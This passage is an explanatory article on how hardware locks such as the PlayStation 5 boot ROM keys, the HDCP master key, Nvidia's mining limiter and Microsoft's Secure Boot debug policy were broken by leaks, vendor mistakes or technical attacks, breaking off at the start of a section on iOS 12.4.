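# Insider leaks, accidental releases and vendor errors as ways hardware locks were broken

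## How a hardware lock works and what counts as a leak or a vendor error

A hardware lock is a restriction that a device enforces on its own user and that is anchored in the device's chips. Devices with such locks include games consoles that run only games their maker has approved, phones that refuse unofficial operating systems, graphics cards that slow down one kind of calculation, and disc players that will not send a film to an unlicensed recorder. These locks are difficult to protect because the owner has the device at home and can use as much time and as many tools on it as they like. In 1999 the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack wrote about the problem of giving people devices that contain secrets those people must not learn. They were writing about smart cards, but Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, considered the lessons just as applicable to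 consoles.

Hackers have defeated many hardware locks by exploiting a mistake in the device's software or by disturbing its circuits until it malfunctions. Other locks failed without an attack on the device, because someone stole the key that makes it accept software, a company published the wrong file, a test machine meant for engineers reached the open market, or an employee sold access. What happens when a device starts explains why a lock can fail in these ways.

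### The boot chain

A device starts by running a series of programs, each of which loads the next. *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence for a chip that combines ordinary processor cores with reprogrammable circuits. Consoles, phones and many PCs broadly follow the same pattern.

The first code to run is the boot ROM, which the manufacturer writes into the chip and nobody can change afterwards. It loads a second program, the bootloader, from ordinary storage. An owner could have rewritten that storage, so the boot ROM checks a digital signature to confirm that the bootloader comes from the vendor. The vendor computes this signature over the bootloader with a private key, called the signing key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file, but cannot use it to sign a different file.

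The vendor ships the public key with the bootloader. Because an attacker could attach their own key instead, the vendor or its factory also stores a fingerprint of the right key in the chip during manufacture. This fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that in practice no other key will reproduce. It usually sits in fuses, which are settings that the factory can burn once and never reset. At every start, the boot ROM computes the fingerprint of the attached key and compares it with the stored one. If they match, it uses the key to check the bootloader's signature. The device does not start if either check fails. Otherwise, the bootloader runs and checks the next program in the same way, and so on up to the operating system, which controls what the user may run.

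The boot ROM and the key data beside it form the root of trust, the fixed starting point for all later checks. Because it is fixed, a vendor cannot repair a flaw in the boot ROM of a device it has already sold. The vendor also cannot make that device require a different signing key, unless it built in a way to change keys at manufacture. Vendors have more options later in the chain for revocation, which means telling devices or servers to stop trusting a key or a signed file. An update can include a list of files to reject, and some devices burn another fuse during a security update so that older versions no longer start.

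### What each kind of key permits

Vendors usually sign their software and also encrypt it with a shared secret key. The same key encrypts and decrypts, so every device that has to read the software must contain the key or be able to derive it. *Security Highlight* (2022), from the device security testing company Keysight, explains that encryption keeps software confidential but doesn't show who made it. Confidentiality protects the vendor's intellectual property and hides security flaws from people who would look for them, and Keysight considers the second purpose the more important one as software grows. Somebody who obtains the shared key can read the bootloader and encrypt an altered version, but the boot ROM will reject that version because it lacks a valid signature.

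An attestation key is a secret that a device uses to prove it is genuine and unmodified. In the design that Shen and colleagues describe, a provisioning service makes each new device generate its own private key, burns that key into the device, and publishes the matching public key next to the device's serial number. The device can later use its private key to sign a report containing its identity and the fingerprint of the program it is running. A remote user checks the signature before trusting the device. Anyone who copies the attestation key out of the device can sign false reports on any computer.

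| Key | Where it normally sits | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key (private) | With the vendor, outside every device | Make software that devices accept as the vendor's |
| Public key for checking signatures | In the device or attached to the software | Check signatures, nothing more |
| Shared encryption key | In every device of a model, or derivable there | Read the software and search it for flaws |
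| Attestation key | In one device, sometimes in a whole batch | Pass off another machine as a genuine device |

The table also helps explain where an exposed key probably came from. A determined owner can, in principle, extract a shared key or an attestation key from hardware they bought. The signing key was never in that hardware, so if it becomes public, either someone with custody of it lost it or a mathematical mistake allowed outsiders to work it out. Sony made such a mistake with the PlayStation 3 when it reused a number that should have been random for each signature, which allowed hackers to calculate the private key.

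All this assumes that the vendor uses each kind of key for its proper purpose. The processor maker AMD did not do so for microcode, the low-level instructions that govern how a processor behaves. *Entrysign* (Rizzo, Janke and colleagues, 2025) showed that AMD's chips from Zen 1 to Zen 5 checked microcode updates with a scheme that relied on a fixed secret built into the hardware. Once the researchers had extracted that secret from an older chip, they could use it, in effect, as a signing key to forge updates that the processors accepted.

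### What the lock depends on outside the chip

The boot ROM can check that a file carries the vendor's signature, but not whether the vendor meant to release the file or whether the person who signed it worked for the vendor. The lock therefore also depends on the people who hold the signing key and on how they decide what to sign and publish.

The lock also depends on the factory, which burns the fingerprint into the fuses and sets the fuse that marks a device as a production unit. In Shen and colleagues' design, a provisioning service separate from the manufacturer oversees the making of the device's private key, publishes the list of public keys that everyone else relies on, and signs the first bootloader. If that service is careless, every check on the device can succeed yet provide little assurance.

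Engineers cannot work on a fully locked machine, so vendors give them development units that allow debugging and have some checks turned off. Often these units differ from the shop version more in settings and signed files than in circuitry. In November 2021 Andy Nguyen, a security engineer at Google, posted a screenshot of a PlayStation 5 showing a debug menu that, according to TheSixthAxis (2021), normally appears only on developers' machines. Factories and repair centres have service tools, either hardware or signed software, that can override the normal checks so that technicians can revive a device that will not start. Where several companies build products around the same chip, each may hold its own keys.

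The hardware engineer behind bunnie studios ranks human mistakes, such as weak passwords and falling for fraudulent emails, as the largest way into a secure chip, followed by errors in protocols and then software bugs. Reading a secret directly out of the silicon comes last, since it requires physical possession and happens on a scale of microns. The engineer argues that people fear these routes in roughly the reverse order. The ranking gives some reason to expect locks to fail through human error, but it is one practitioner's judgement, with no count of cases behind it, and it concerns users' mistakes at least as much as vendors'.

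### Leak, vendor error or technical attack

These failures can usefully be sorted by where the decisive secret or permission came from. If it left the custody of the vendor or one of its partners through theft, an insider or a mistake, the break was a leak. If the vendor's own release, signing or key handling supplied it, the break was a vendor error. If outsiders got it from the device by finding a flaw or extracting a secret, the break was a technical attack. A break that exploits a flaw in the lock's design or code counts as a technical attack even though the vendor wrote the code, because otherwise nearly every break would be a vendor error.

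Two incidents involving Boot Guard, Intel's version of the boot-chain check for PCs, show the difference between a leak and a vendor error. Slides from UEFI DevCon (2025) record a 2023 data breach at the computer maker MSI and a firmware package from another maker, Clevo, that contained private Boot Guard keys. The MSI breach was a leak by theft. The Clevo incident could also be called a leak, but "vendor error" describes the cause better because the company's own package exposed the keys. Some vendor errors involve no secret. Nvidia once published a driver that lacked the restriction it was supposed to enforce, and companies whose products appear in LABScon's *PKfail* (2024) shipped computers that still relied on test keys.

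Exposure is also different from a break. A secret or permission is exposed once it becomes available to outsiders, whether or not anyone uses it. A break means that someone defeated the restriction in practice. News reports tend to appear when the exposure happens, and a break may follow years later or never.

A leak was decisive if the method people actually used to break the lock would have failed had the leaked item stayed secret. If the item only saved time, for example because stolen source code helped a hacker find an exploitable bug sooner, the break was a technical attack that a leak assisted. Which of these happened can be hard to judge from outside, because hackers seldom explain what they were reading when they found a bug.

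### The PlayStation 5 boot ROM keys

On 31 December 2025, values that people in the console-hacking scene identified as the boot ROM keys of Sony's PlayStation 5 appeared online. Much of the press coverage drew on The CyberSec Guru's blog post *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), which called the event a leak and said that anyone with the keys could sign their own bootloader and the console would accept it. TechSpot likewise reported that the keys verify the bootloader's signature. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* was more cautious about the consequences. It said that the keys would let people decrypt and study the bootloader but did not amount to a jailbreak (a method of running unapproved software), and that Sony could not change them in consoles it had already sold.

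The claim about signing does not hold up. A console needs a key to decrypt the bootloader and a public key to check its signature. It never needs the private signing key, so values from its boot ROM would not include one. Keysight had made this point about an earlier episode, in November 2021, when the hacking group fail0verflow announced that it had obtained all of the console's symmetric (shared secret) root keys from software (TechSpot, 2021). The group did not publish them. Keysight noted that the signing key remained safe and that the real danger would develop more slowly, as people who could read the code found more bugs in it. It put the console's software at about 50 million lines and gave one flaw per thousand lines as a rule of thumb, which would mean some 50,000 flaws, only a few of them exploitable.

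It is unclear whether the keys were leaked, because the people who posted them left no known account of how they got them. In gloxkiqcza's forum thread *Sony PS5 ROM keys leaked* (2026), a commenter named bri3d attributed them to fault injection, or glitching. Lu (2019), in *Glitching a $20k Piece of History*, defines a glitch attack as abusing the way transistors respond to extreme changes in their operating environment, so that the hardware makes mistakes such as skipping an instruction. According to bri3d, a glitch had pushed the chip into a test mode that bypasses the boot checks.

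One forum comment is weak evidence, but the circumstances are consistent with it. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), by Robert Buhren and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin, had presented fault injection against AMD's secure processor, the part of the chip that handles the first stages of start-up. The PlayStation 5 has an AMD chip with such a processor. On 27 December 2025, four days before the keys appeared, a hacker known as tihmstar spoke about the same component at the yearly congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association. In the summary of the talk, *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths* (2025), tihmstar describes buying cheap desktop circuit boards that carry the console's chip, with its graphics part disabled, and finding at least six bugs that no update can fix. *39c3*, a write-up by an attendee, nebelwelt, mentions the extraction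 of boot ROMs, and King of Computer Media's *German security researchers have successfully bypassed the PS5's security mechanisms* (2026) reports a method for copying protected keys out of the chip.

None of this proves that the published values came from tihmstar's work. The summary includes the disclaimer "not a console hacking talk", and tihmstar warns that some of the findings do not apply to the console. But the evidence does show that outsiders could obtain secrets of this kind from hardware on general sale, and there is no comparable evidence of a loss at Sony or AMD. The most likely class is therefore a technical attack, and "leak" in the headlines probably referred to the publication of the values rather than to how they were obtained.

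Publishing the keys was also an exposure, and for at least the next eight months it was not a break. In early September 2026, *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026) reported that a hacker had found two "use-after-free" bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up, and planned to release a jailbreak based on them. By the end of the month, a jailbreak named Relapse was circulating. It worked on most versions of the console's software but not the newest, 14.00.00, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). That failure on the newest version is what one would expect if the jailbreak relied on an ordinary software bug. Studying the decrypted bootloader may have helped someone develop it, but neither report connects the jailbreak with the published keys.

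### The HDCP master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, protects video on the cable between devices such as a disc player and a television. It encrypts the picture and lets each device confirm that the other is licensed. *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, from CITP at Princeton University, explains that the central HDCP authority uses a single master key, which only it is supposed to know, to generate a public key and a private key for each device.

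In September 2010 someone posted the HDCP master key on the internet. *Intel Investigating HDCP Master Key Exposure* (Prince, 2010) reported that Intel was still trying to find out how it had got there, and Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that the company had confirmed the key was real. It looked like a typical leak, because a secret that one organisation was supposed to hold had become public.

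Someone could also have calculated the master key from the private keys of individual devices. The master key is a table of 40 by 40 numbers. A device's private key consists of sums of entries from that table, and its public key determines which entries go into each sum. Each private key extracted from a device therefore gives a set of linear equations for the table's entries, and with enough devices the equations have only one solution. The cryptographer Scott Crosby had described weaknesses in the protocol in 2001, and when the master key appeared he said that the keys from as few as 40 televisions and monitors would be enough to calculate it.

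In a talk on 28 December 2024, listed in the Chaos Computer Club's programme, *The master key* (2024), two hackers, segher and Wanda, said that in 2010 they had derived the key from public sources and a quantity of cheap hardware, and then posted it. Theirs is the only first-hand account, and it matches what Crosby had said was possible. The HDCP case therefore counts as a technical attack. Even if one of their public sources originated with a careless manufacturer, they still had to calculate the key, which was possible only because of a weakness in the design.

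The exposure was about as complete as one can be. An Intel spokesperson acknowledged, in remarks that TechSpot reprinted, that the key could generate valid device keys. Revoking a pirate's device key therefore achieves little, because the pirate can make another. Intel still expected the system to remain effective because several hundred licensed manufacturers would go on using it. Intel said that if a device that exploited the key appeared, the company would have legal remedies, chiefly under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

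## Nvidia's mining limiter: the accidental driver and the 2022 theft

A vendor error, a leak and a technical attack all affected Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining within fifteen months of its launch. Nvidia first disabled the limit by publishing the wrong driver. Hackers later stole the company's source code and offered a bypass for sale. A little over two months after that, the makers of mining software restored full speed on most of the limited cards without explaining how.

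### What the limiter did

Until September 2022, people could earn new units of the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, which meant having a computer repeatedly guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. Miners call each guess a hash and measure a graphics card's speed in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). According to Sophos' *Ransomware with a difference* (2022), graphics cards mine five to ten times as fast as an ordinary processor for the same electricity. As Ethereum's price climbed in the winter of 2020–21, miners bought cards in bulk and gamers struggled to find any.

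On 18 February 2021, a week before its GeForce RTX 3060 card went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card would mine Ethereum at about half speed. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a post on the company's blog, presented the limit as a way to get cards to gamers. It also introduced a separate line of mining processors, which had no display outputs and so were useless for games.

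Nvidia had commercial reasons too. Its mining processors sold for higher prices, as Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* on the hardware site AnandTech. If miners did not buy gaming cards, they also could not resell them cheaply when mining collapsed, as they had in 2018.

The limiter had to recognise mining without slowing anything else. Wuebbling said only that the card's driver, the program the operating system uses to control the card, looked for "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm. According to Smith, those attributes are easy to spot. Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory, so its speed depends on how fast the memory delivers data. Games and most other heavy calculations use the card differently. Smith had not seen the limiter slow any other task on the RTX 3060.

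Nvidia said that miners could not remove the limit by editing the driver, which would have worked if the limit had existed only there. On 19 February its spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo described a "secure handshake" on Twitter between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (the start-up code stored on the card, or vBIOS). Nvidia also said that owners could not escape the limit by going back to an older driver, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

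Nvidia did not publish the details of the handshake, but its general form is familiar from the boot chain. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes signature checks on both the firmware and the driver. These checks tied the limit to the card, so it counts as a hardware lock even though the driver detected mining.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) considered how someone might get around the limit. Nvidia had been encrypting its firmware for several years, so owners could load firmware from another card but not edit their own. A miner would need either firmware written from scratch or a version without the limit, leaked by a card maker or another company in the supply chain. The article judged the leak more likely but added that someone would still have to rewrite the driver to match. It was right to consider sources inside the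 industry, but what got out was a driver that Nvidia itself accidentally released.

### Driver 470.05

In March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, to software developers and to members of Windows Insider, Microsoft's programme for people who test early versions of Windows. Its main new feature let programs running under Linux inside Windows use the graphics card for calculation. It also let the RTX 3060 mine Ethereum at full speed.

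The Japanese site PC Watch first reported the effect around 15 March. According to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021), PC Watch used a modified driver and modified firmware, which would have made it a technical attack. The German site HardwareLuxx then found that neither modification was necessary. It reported just over 35 MH/s with the test driver and replacement firmware, and more than 41 MH/s after restoring the original firmware, in a passage quoted in The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptomining Limiter Can Be Bypassed*. A second German site, ComputerBase, confirmed that the driver alone was enough.

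Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* has the cleanest comparison, with the same mining program run on the same card before and after a driver change. The speed rose from just under 22 to just under 42 MH/s, and reached 50.2 MH/s when the memory ran faster than its factory setting. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* gave 25 MH/s with the limit and 45 to 50 without it. The upper end of that range probably reflects cards that miners had tuned, but both reports show that the driver roughly doubled the speed.

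Nvidia soon admitted the mistake. Del Rizzo told TechRadar (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*) that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" which removed the limiter "in some configurations", and that Nvidia had withdrawn it. Some readers of the hardware sites suspected Nvidia had released the driver on purpose to sell more cards. Nobody produced evidence for that, and the company had little to gain, since it was already selling every card it could make.

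The driver probably did not break the secure handshake, although Notebookcheck thought it had and could not explain how. As Smith pointed out, this was a legitimate signed driver, so the card accepted it. Nobody had forged a signature or extracted a key.

The phrase "in some configurations" referred to checks that still worked. According to Notebookcheck, HardwareLuxx found that the limit disappeared only when the RTX 3060 was the computer's main graphics card and had a display attached. Otherwise the limiter started again after a few minutes. The card also needed at least eight data lanes to the motherboard. These conditions suited a gamer with one card and a monitor, but not a typical mining machine, which has many cards, no monitors and a cheap single-lane adapter for each card.

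The remaining checks were weak. Tom's Hardware's *Crypto Miners Fool Nvidia's Anti-Mining Limiter With $6 HDMI Dummy Plug* describes a user of the forum Quasar Zone who ran four cards at about 48 MH/s each on an old motherboard with enough wide slots. The driver could detect that something was plugged into the display socket but not whether it was a real screen, so a plug costing about six dollars passed the check. Another user then reached 337 MH/s with seven cards. The plugs and motherboards would not have defeated the limiter without the driver, which Tom's Hardware called "pivotal" even though it thought miners might eventually have found another way round.

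Nvidia took the driver off its website, but people had already copied it and uploaded it elsewhere. Nvidia had no way to make cards already in use reject those copies. Smith noted that the driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. Miners also have little reason to install later drivers, which mostly bring improvements for new games.

The mistake was more damaging because the RTX 3060 was new. Smith explained to a reader that every earlier driver for the card had contained the limiter, so Nvidia had been right that going back to an older version would not help. Driver 470.05 was the first that let miners avoid the limiter. Legit Reviews calculated that a card running at 50 MH/s would earn about $5.35 a day after electricity and repay its official price of $329 in roughly 62 days. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, and large mining companies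 mostly used Linux.

### Revised cards and partial workarounds

Nvidia could not fix the cards it had already sold, so it changed new ones, starting with a revised RTX 3060 that began shipping in mid-May 2021. Later that month it added the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, models that had gone on sale in 2020 without it. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that shops and packaging would label these three models "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, a name that came to mean the limiter itself. The RTX 3090, the most expensive card in the series, never got the limiter. Smith thought its price already made it less attractive to miners.

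The main technical change was new firmware that required a minimum driver version. Smith gave the minimum as 466.71 for the three newly limited models. For the RTX 3060, HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* quoted Nvidia's notes to driver 466.24, which described the updated limiter as "required for product shipped starting mid-May". This is a simple form of revocation, because the old drivers still have valid signatures but don't work with the new cards.

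The accidental driver was version 470.05, which is higher than either minimum, so a plain comparison of version numbers would have let it through. If the revised cards did exclude it, they must have done so some other way. The driver may not have recognised them, because a driver normally works only with the chips on its built-in list. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA announces 'Lite Hash Rate' anti-mining refresh* (2021) reported that the card maker Galax listed the revised models with new chip numbers.

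Miners had no driver to download this time, so they had to attack the limiter itself. By August 2021 their programs could recover about 70% of a revised card's full speed. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Have Been Unlocked*, names two of these programs, NBMiner and QuickMiner, and says later versions reached 80%. QuickMiner came from NiceHash, a mining software company. A third program, T-Rex, left the limiter in place for Ethereum and used the card's idle capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time.

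These technical attacks took away much of the limiter's value, though Mujtaba still credits it with some effect. Miners avoided cards with the limiter at first, and dealers charged more for older cards without it.

### The Lapsus$ theft

In February 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia's internal network, and The Telegraph reported the intrusion on 25 February. A day later Lapsus$, an extortion group that also tried to recruit insiders at other companies, claimed responsibility, according to HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*. The group said it had spent about a week in Nvidia's systems and copied a terabyte of data, including circuit schematics and the source code of drivers and firmware. It also claimed that Nvidia had hacked it back and encrypted the stolen files, but that it had kept a backup.

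Much of this comes from the thieves' own claims. Nvidia confirmed less, saying in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* (2022) that the intruder had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to publish it. The published files are firmer evidence. On 28 February TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware* (2022) reported an 18.8-gigabyte archive that unpacked into more than 400,000 files, mostly source code. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* listed drivers for gaming and data-centre cards among the contents, along with configuration files for unreleased Nvidia chips. The archive was only about a fiftieth of what the group said it had.

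The central demand from Lapsus$ was that Nvidia issue an update removing the mining limiter from every card in the series. The group made this demand in a message that Sophos reproduced, and threatened to publish a folder of hardware designs if Nvidia refused. It later also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers permanently open source. The group presented these demands as help for miners and gamers.

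Lapsus$ was also selling what it called "full LHR V2", apparently a tool to remove the limiter from cards based on either of two larger Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis says the group used the stolen source code to rebuild the driver without the limiter and sold it for $10 before raising the price to $1 million. Sophos doubted that the tool existed, and noted that the group was demanding an update from Nvidia that would have made the tool worthless.

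Another reason for doubt is that a driver rebuilt from the source code without the limiter would not have Nvidia's signature. If the card checked signatures as Smith described, the group would have needed either the right signing key or a flaw in the check. SemiAnalysis does not say how the group solved this problem. A working tool remains possible, but there is no independent test of one. The $1 million price was also strange, since free programs already recovered most of the lost speed.

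Another supposed unlocker had circulated about a week before the group's announcement and turned out to contain malware. It appeared before anyone could have obtained the stolen files from Lapsus$, and there is no sign that it was connected to the theft. The deception worked because many miners wanted an unlocker badly enough to run an unknown program.

The theft did lead to a confirmed abuse of Nvidia's signature, though against a different check. The published files included two of the company's code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to confirm who made a program or driver. Criminals began signing malware with them, so they must also have had the matching private keys. Both certificates had expired years earlier. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* gives their validity periods as 2011 to 2014 and 2015 to 2018.

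Expiry gave little protection because Windows still accepted drivers with certificates from before 29 July 2015, an exception Microsoft had made that year to keep old devices working. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that all the malware seen up to then used the certificate that had expired in 2014. Administrators could block that certificate, but each had to do so on their own computers.

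Windows accepted files signed with these certificates as coming from Nvidia. That does not establish that the graphics card would have accepted the same signature, and the reported misuse involved malware rather than drivers without the limiter. The theft therefore left the mining lock exposed, but is not confirmed to have broken it.

In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had committed offences against Nvidia and other companies, as Bloomberg Law's *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023) reported. Police had arrested both in January 2022, a month before the Nvidia hack, according to SC Media's *Teen Lapsus$ hackers found guilty of high-profile cyberattacks*.

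### The full unlock, and whether the stolen files helped

In May 2022 NiceHash released a version of QuickMiner that it said restored full mining speed on most limited cards. A Tom's Hardware reviewer tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti for *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, and the speed rose from 77 to between 108 and 110 MH/s. The starting speed was about 70% of the final one, which suggests that an earlier workaround was already active. The new program did not unlock two models with a third version of the limiter, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. Later that month NiceHash reached 90% of full speed on those.

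Within days of the first release, NBMiner also offered a full unlock. Driver source code had been public since the end of February, so people wondered whether the programmers had used it.

The timing is the best evidence that the developers of mining programs had used the stolen source code. Their programs had been stuck at 70 to 80% of full speed for about nine months, then reached 100% soon after the code appeared. Two teams got there almost together. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* found this suspicious and guessed that the teams had talked to each other or that Nvidia had helped them. The coincidence would be explained equally well if both teams had used the stolen files.

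NiceHash's silence about its method is harder to interpret, because its programmers would have had good reason to keep quiet whether or not they had worked from stolen code. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggested that the company wanted to keep Nvidia from fixing the weakness, while KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs* suggested that it wanted to keep rivals from copying the method. If copying was a realistic danger, it could also explain NBMiner's quick success, since NBMiner's programmers could have reverse-engineered QuickMiner.

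The history of the programs also makes independent discovery plausible. Both teams had been working on the limiter since at least the previous summer and had recovered most of the speed before the theft. Going from 80% to 100% did not obviously require inside information. The third version of the limiter was on cards that Nvidia had launched in January 2022, so the stolen driver code may well have covered it, yet NiceHash took longer to weaken that version and did not remove it completely. This is only weak evidence against the stolen code as the explanation, because someone can understand how a lock works and still be unable to break it.

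One version of the theory, that miners used a driver rebuilt from the stolen source, looks unlikely. They would have had to install that driver, but in NBMiner's release notes, which Neowin reproduced, its programmers listed versions of Nvidia's own drivers on which they had tested the unlock, and told users to run the program with administrator rights. In later notes, they warned that the unlock failed with newer drivers. This suggests that the program exploited a weakness in certain official drivers, and that Nvidia then fixed it.

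It is unclear whether reading the stolen code helped someone find that weakness. A first-hand account from the programmers or a close comparison of their programs with the stolen files could settle the question, but neither has appeared. The unlock is best classed as a technical attack, possibly assisted by the leak.

### The end of the limiter

By then a full unlock was worth much less than it would have been a year earlier. In March 2021, an RTX 3060 could earn back its price in about two months. Tom's Hardware estimated that in May 2022 an RTX 3080 Ti earned around $3.50 a day and would take nearly a year to earn back its price. Ethereum's developers were also preparing to replace mining with proof of stake, in which people who deposit coins as a guarantee confirm the transactions. They made the change in September 2022, which ended Ethereum mining.

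Nvidia then dropped the limiter without announcing it. In October an RTX 3080 Ti owner found that driver 522.25 doubled the card's mining speed to 112 MH/s, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported the same for a new Linux driver.

The driver Nvidia released by mistake in March 2021 probably gave miners full speed on the first RTX 3060 cards many months before they would have achieved it themselves, during the period when mining paid best. The limiter on those cards lasted less than three weeks after they went on sale. Miners had the same motives to break the limiter on the revised cards, but outsiders took about three months to recover 70% of the speed and about a year to recover all of it. Some of that difference may be due to improvements in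 the limiter.

| Date | Step | Class | Effect on the limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia publishes driver 470.05 | Vendor error | Broken on the first RTX 3060 cards, under certain conditions |
| March 2021 | Miners meet those conditions with dummy plugs and suitable motherboards | Technical attack that depended on the vendor error | Broken on up to seven cards in one computer |
| August 2021 | Mining programs recover about 70% of full speed | Technical attack | Partly broken on revised cards |
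| February 2022 | A fake unlocker spreads malware | None of the three | None |
| February 2022 | Lapsus$ steals source code and publishes part of it | Leak (theft) | Exposure, no confirmed break |
| February–March 2022 | Lapsus$ offers a bypass for sale | Leak, if the tool existed | No confirmed break |
| March 2022 | Criminals sign malware with stolen certificates | Leak (theft) | None; the signatures deceived Windows |
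| May 2022 | QuickMiner and NBMiner restore full speed on most cards | Technical attack; help from the leak unproven | Broken |
| May 2022 | NiceHash recovers 90% on cards with the third version | Technical attack | Mostly broken |
| September 2022 | Ethereum ends mining | None of the three | Limiter loses its purpose |
| October 2022 | Nvidia releases drivers without the limiter | None of the three; apparently a deliberate choice | Removed |

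## Signed software released by mistake or never withdrawn

Devices keep accepting a signed file until the vendor gets them to refuse it, even if the vendor released the file by mistake, as Nvidia did with driver 470.05, or somebody later finds a flaw in it.

Signed software can be difficult to withdraw on PCs. They check boot programs using Secure Boot, part of UEFI, the firmware that starts a modern PC. According to *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026), a report by the security company ESET, the firmware holds one list of certificates and file fingerprints to accept and another of those to reject. A boot program runs only if the first list covers it and the second does not. Most PC makers put Microsoft's certificates on the accept list, so nearly every PC will run a boot program that Microsoft has signed. Microsoft also manages the reject list and distributes additions to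 it. Secure Boot does not check whether certificates have expired.

A typical PC reserves only 32 kilobytes for the reject list, and the response to a single flaw in 2020, BootHole, used about a third of that with 150 file fingerprints and three certificates. Microsoft and its partners have since introduced rollback protection, which blocks old versions instead of individual files. Each boot program carries a version number covered by its signature, and the PC stores the lowest number it will accept. Raising that minimum blocks all earlier versions. But ESET explains that in the Linux scheme, one of the boot programs checks the version numbers, and copies of that program written before the scheme existed don't perform the check.

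### The Secure Boot debug policy

Unlike owners of many desktop PCs, owners of Windows RT tablets, Windows Phones and HoloLens headsets could not switch Secure Boot off. SecurityWeek reported that configuration changes on those devices were made through policies, which are signed files loaded by Microsoft's boot manager (the program that starts Windows). One policy turned off the check on the operating system's signature, apparently so that Microsoft's programmers could test new builds.

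In August 2016, two researchers using the names slipstream and my123 revealed that this policy had become public. Threatpost's *Microsoft Mistakenly Leaks Secure Boot Key* reported that Microsoft had published it by mistake. Microsoft did not explain how this happened in its security bulletins.

The policy was dangerous because older boot managers misread it. *Microsoft Leaks Its Golden Key* (2016) quotes an explanation by the security developer Matthew Garrett. A full policy includes a device ID. While developing the 2016 Anniversary Update of Windows 10, Microsoft introduced supplementary policies, which have no device ID and only add to a policy already in place. Boot managers from before that update loaded a supplementary policy as if it were a full one, and it replaced the built-in policy. A file that only enabled one feature therefore removed all the other restrictions, and the device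 would start any operating system, including one that an attacker had altered.

No signing key had escaped, although the researchers called the policy a "golden key" and some press reports said that Microsoft had released its keys. People who had the policy could not sign new software as Microsoft, and Microsoft could block the file without replacing any key. The method also needed the flaw in the old boot managers, but it would have failed if the policy had stayed inside Microsoft, so the case is better described as vendor error.

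Microsoft needed at least two attempts to close the hole. The researchers had reported it in March 2016, and according to Fortune's *uh oh microsoft leaks golden keys to windows devices* (2016), the company apparently dismissed their work before paying them a reward. On 12 July, Microsoft (2016) issued an update that blocked the affected policies. The researchers got round it because an attacker could still tamper with the boot manager. On 9 August, Microsoft (2016) issued a second update that also blocked affected boot managers. Slipstream checked several boot managers against the new blocklist and found none on it, but said the check might have used the wrong fingerprints. The researchers doubted that Microsoft could ever block every boot manager older than a certain date, because installation discs, recovery partitions and backups depend on them.

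A Microsoft spokesperson told Threatpost that the technique "does not apply to desktop or enterprise PC systems", that it required both physical access and administrator rights on ARM and RT devices, and that it did not compromise encryption. In its own bulletins, however, Microsoft listed desktop and server editions of Windows as affected and said that an attacker needed either administrator rights or physical access. It also warned that an attacker could bypass the Secure Boot check that supports BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows.

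The two accounts are partly compatible. The spokesperson was talking about a jailbreak, which is of little use to someone who can turn Secure Boot off. Bypassing a check that supports BitLocker is also not the same as breaking BitLocker's encryption. But Secure Boot on an ordinary PC protects the owner from intruders, and the spokesperson did not address that risk. Both bulletins listed no known exploitation.

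### iOS 12.4

Apple has closer control over what its devices install. Whenever an iPhone installs a version of iOS, an Apple server must sign a permission for that version on that phone. Once Apple stops signing an old version, owners can no longer go back to it. This is strong rollback protection, but it does not help when the newest version contains an old flaw.

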